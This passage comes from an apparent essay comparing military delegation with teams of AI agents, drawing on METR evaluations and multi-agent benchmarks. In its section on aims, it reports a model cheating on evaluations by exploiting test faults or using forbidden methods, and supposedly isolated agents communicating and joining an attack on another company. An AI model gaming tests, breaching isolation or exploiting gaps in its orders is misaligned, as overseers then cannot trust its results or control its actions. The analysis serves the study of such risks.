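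Real copies fall between the two columns, since they work from different information and a model's output varies from run to run. METR's data on GPT-5 give some idea of how much they differ. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Ten copies would therefore have solved at most about two thirds of the tasks, whereas if every attempt had been an independent coin toss, they would almost certainly have produced at least one success on any given task. Somebody would also have had to recognize which answer was right.

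*MAESTRO* (2026), a set of tests for teams of agents, found that each underlying model had its own pattern of failures. This is a reason to mix models, much as an army might want both cautious and bold generals, but agents in a mixed team are less able to predict each other's choices.

The case for delegating to AI agents depends on whether a human or an AI is in command. A human commander cannot read or answer reports as fast as agents act, so he must either delegate or slow them down. Hepworth and colleagues make the same point about machines that lose contact with their operators. A commanding AI could read all 27 platoon reports in full and reply within seconds, which would remove much of the usual reason to delegate. It would still need to delegate if an enemy cut the communication links or if frequent messages risked revealing it.

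### Aims, and whether anyone can check them

Tests of a model's competence don't show what it will try to do. Before Claude Opus 5.5's release in September, METR (2026) examined whether the model would greatly speed up AI research. METR stated that it was not assessing the model's alignment, meaning whether the model pursues the goals its developers intended.

A test of an AI agent's ability can incidentally reveal a problem with its aims. In *Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol*, METR (2026) reported detecting more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR defined cheating as exploiting faults in the test or using forbidden methods instead of solving the task as intended. Its estimate of the model's ability depended heavily on how it counted cheating attempts. Military units under pressure behave similarly when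 they learn to satisfy an inspection and forget its purpose. METR adds that the instructions given to a model can affect how often it cheats, so the rate is not a fixed trait.

Copies of a model need not share aims either. One agent may have orders to save fuel and another to arrive early, and they will then compete for the same road. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) distinguishes teams that fail through incompetence from teams whose members competently pursue their own goals and together cause harm. Agents can also cooperate when nobody wants them to. METR reported in August 2026 that hundreds of OpenAI agents, supposedly isolated from one another, had communicated during an evaluation in July and joined in an attack on another company. So neither a common model nor separate tasks guarantees how copies will act toward each other.

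In the earlier delegation model, a superior could protect himself against a subordinate whose aims differed somewhat from his own by setting a limit in advance. That works only if the subordinate respects the limit. An AI agent that looks for gaps in the rules of a test may look for gaps in its orders too.

Armies hope to settle such doubts by testing. In June 2026 the US Department of War announced Agent Network, a system of AI agents that will scan intelligence and offer options to commanders, and promised rigorous testing. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviews 240 documented testing practices, identifies eight assumptions behind them, and argues that AI agents weaken all eight. For instance, testers assume that the system they examined is the one that will go into service, but an agent with a memory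 can change from week to week without a declared update. Two agents that each give sound answers may also produce conflicting plans when an army combines them.

Richard and colleagues did not test any agents, and they left human supervision largely to later work. They think evidence can still support narrow claims, for example that an agent behaves acceptably within a carefully bounded mission. They also want test results to expire. This resembles the American manual's advice to adjust a subordinate's freedom to his training and the risk, although that advice is meant for a commander who knows his subordinates well.

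### Experiments with teams of agents

Cemri and Pan (2025) led a study of why teams of language-model agents fail. They collected 1,642 records of teams working in seven software frameworks and sorted the failures into 14 kinds, in three groups: faults in the design of the system, agents misunderstanding or ignoring one another, and poor checking of results. Failure rates ranged from 41% to 86.7%. The models are now old, and the researchers used a language model to classify so many failures, although they checked its judgements against those of people. *MAESTRO* found that such automatic judges can disagree about the cause of the same failure. The study also cannot show whether a single agent would have done better.

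Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They ran nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, in 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement. In a centralized team, a lead agent divided the work and checked the results. In a decentralized team, agents debated as equals until they agreed. Independent agents worked without communicating, and the program simply joined their answers. A hybrid team had a lead agent, and its members could also talk to each other. Every arrangement had the same tools, instructions and total computing budget as the single agent. The table gives average success rates for three of the arrangements.

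| Task | One agent | Centralized team | Decentralized team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | 61% |
| Web research | 32% | 32% | 35% |
| Office work with many tools | 63% | 62% | 66% |
| Repairing software | 52% | 51% | 49% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | 28% | 33% |

On a sixth set of tasks, which used a computer's command line, centralized teams did worse than a single agent (28% against 34%), while independent agents did about as well as a single agent. Averaged over all the tasks and arrangements, using a team made almost no difference.

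The two extremes differed in how easily the work could be divided. In financial analysis, one agent could study a company's official filings while others looked at news and operations. In Minecraft, each step depended on the one before. A single agent making a wall looked up the recipe, placed the materials and crafted it. A centralized team sent one agent to find the recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see, and only the third agent did necessary work. The most robust statistical finding was that extra agents rarely helped when one agent already solved more than about 45% of the tasks.

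These results support checking by a leader less strongly than one of the paper's headline figures suggests. Kim and colleagues report that independent agents amplified errors by a factor of 17.2 and centralized teams by a factor of 4.4. But these figures estimate the extra work caused by coordination failures, not the number of failed tasks. By their other measure, teams failed at most about 1.3 times as often as a single agent. Error amplification also did not significantly predict performance after the researchers controlled for other features of the teams.

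Two smaller experiments on web research bear more directly on command. Teams with strong subordinates and a weak leader did better than teams with the reverse, for models from all three companies. This fits the armies' view that delegation depends first on competent subordinates. Kim and colleagues also tried 13 teams of mixed models. Centralized mixed teams scored 12.6 percentage points lower than teams made up only of the stronger model, while decentralized ones gained 2 points, mostly because of their stronger members. Mixing models may reduce shared errors, but these teams showed little overall benefit from it.

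None of these arrangements is mission command or detailed command, because a lead agent that divides a task may still leave the method open, and agents that must reach agreement have less freedom than a captain with a mission order. The experiments suggest that an AI could plan dependent steps in one agent and give separable work to many. Armies cannot divide labour as neatly, because one officer cannot hold a front alone.

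The equal budgets also limit what the study shows about a large force of agents. Each member of a team had less computing power than the single agent, whereas an AI with many computers would not have to divide a small budget. Coordination would still take more computation as the force grew. In the study, the number of reasoning steps rose from about 7 for one agent to 44 for a hybrid team, and the largest team had nine members.

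Communication can also make a team worse. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes cases in which agents estimated the probabilities of events. In one, agents criticized each other's answers until a correct minority view disappeared. In another, agents worked in sequence, and the later ones gave a confident answer without checking that the earlier ones had found any real evidence. Both failures also occur on large human staffs. The paper's examples are individual cases, so they do not show how often agents fail in these ways.

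### Opponents who adapt

None of these experiments shows how agents would perform in a long contest against opponents who study them and change their methods. METR's tasks stay the same while an agent works on them, and nobody in Kim's version of Minecraft tried to stop the wall from being built. Kim and colleagues say their tasks lack long-term consequences and feedback from the real world. Hepworth and colleagues consider a thinking enemy one of the main differences between military and civilian robots, but the enemy in their paper exists only in the story.

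A thinking enemy would look for the errors that copies of a model share. A ruse that deceives one captain may fail against the next, but a ruse that deceives one copy will probably work on the others until somebody corrects the model or warns them. The deceived copy could warn all the others within seconds, but only if it realized it had been deceived. In the *MAESTRO* tests, agents that had failed often finished their work without any sign of an error.
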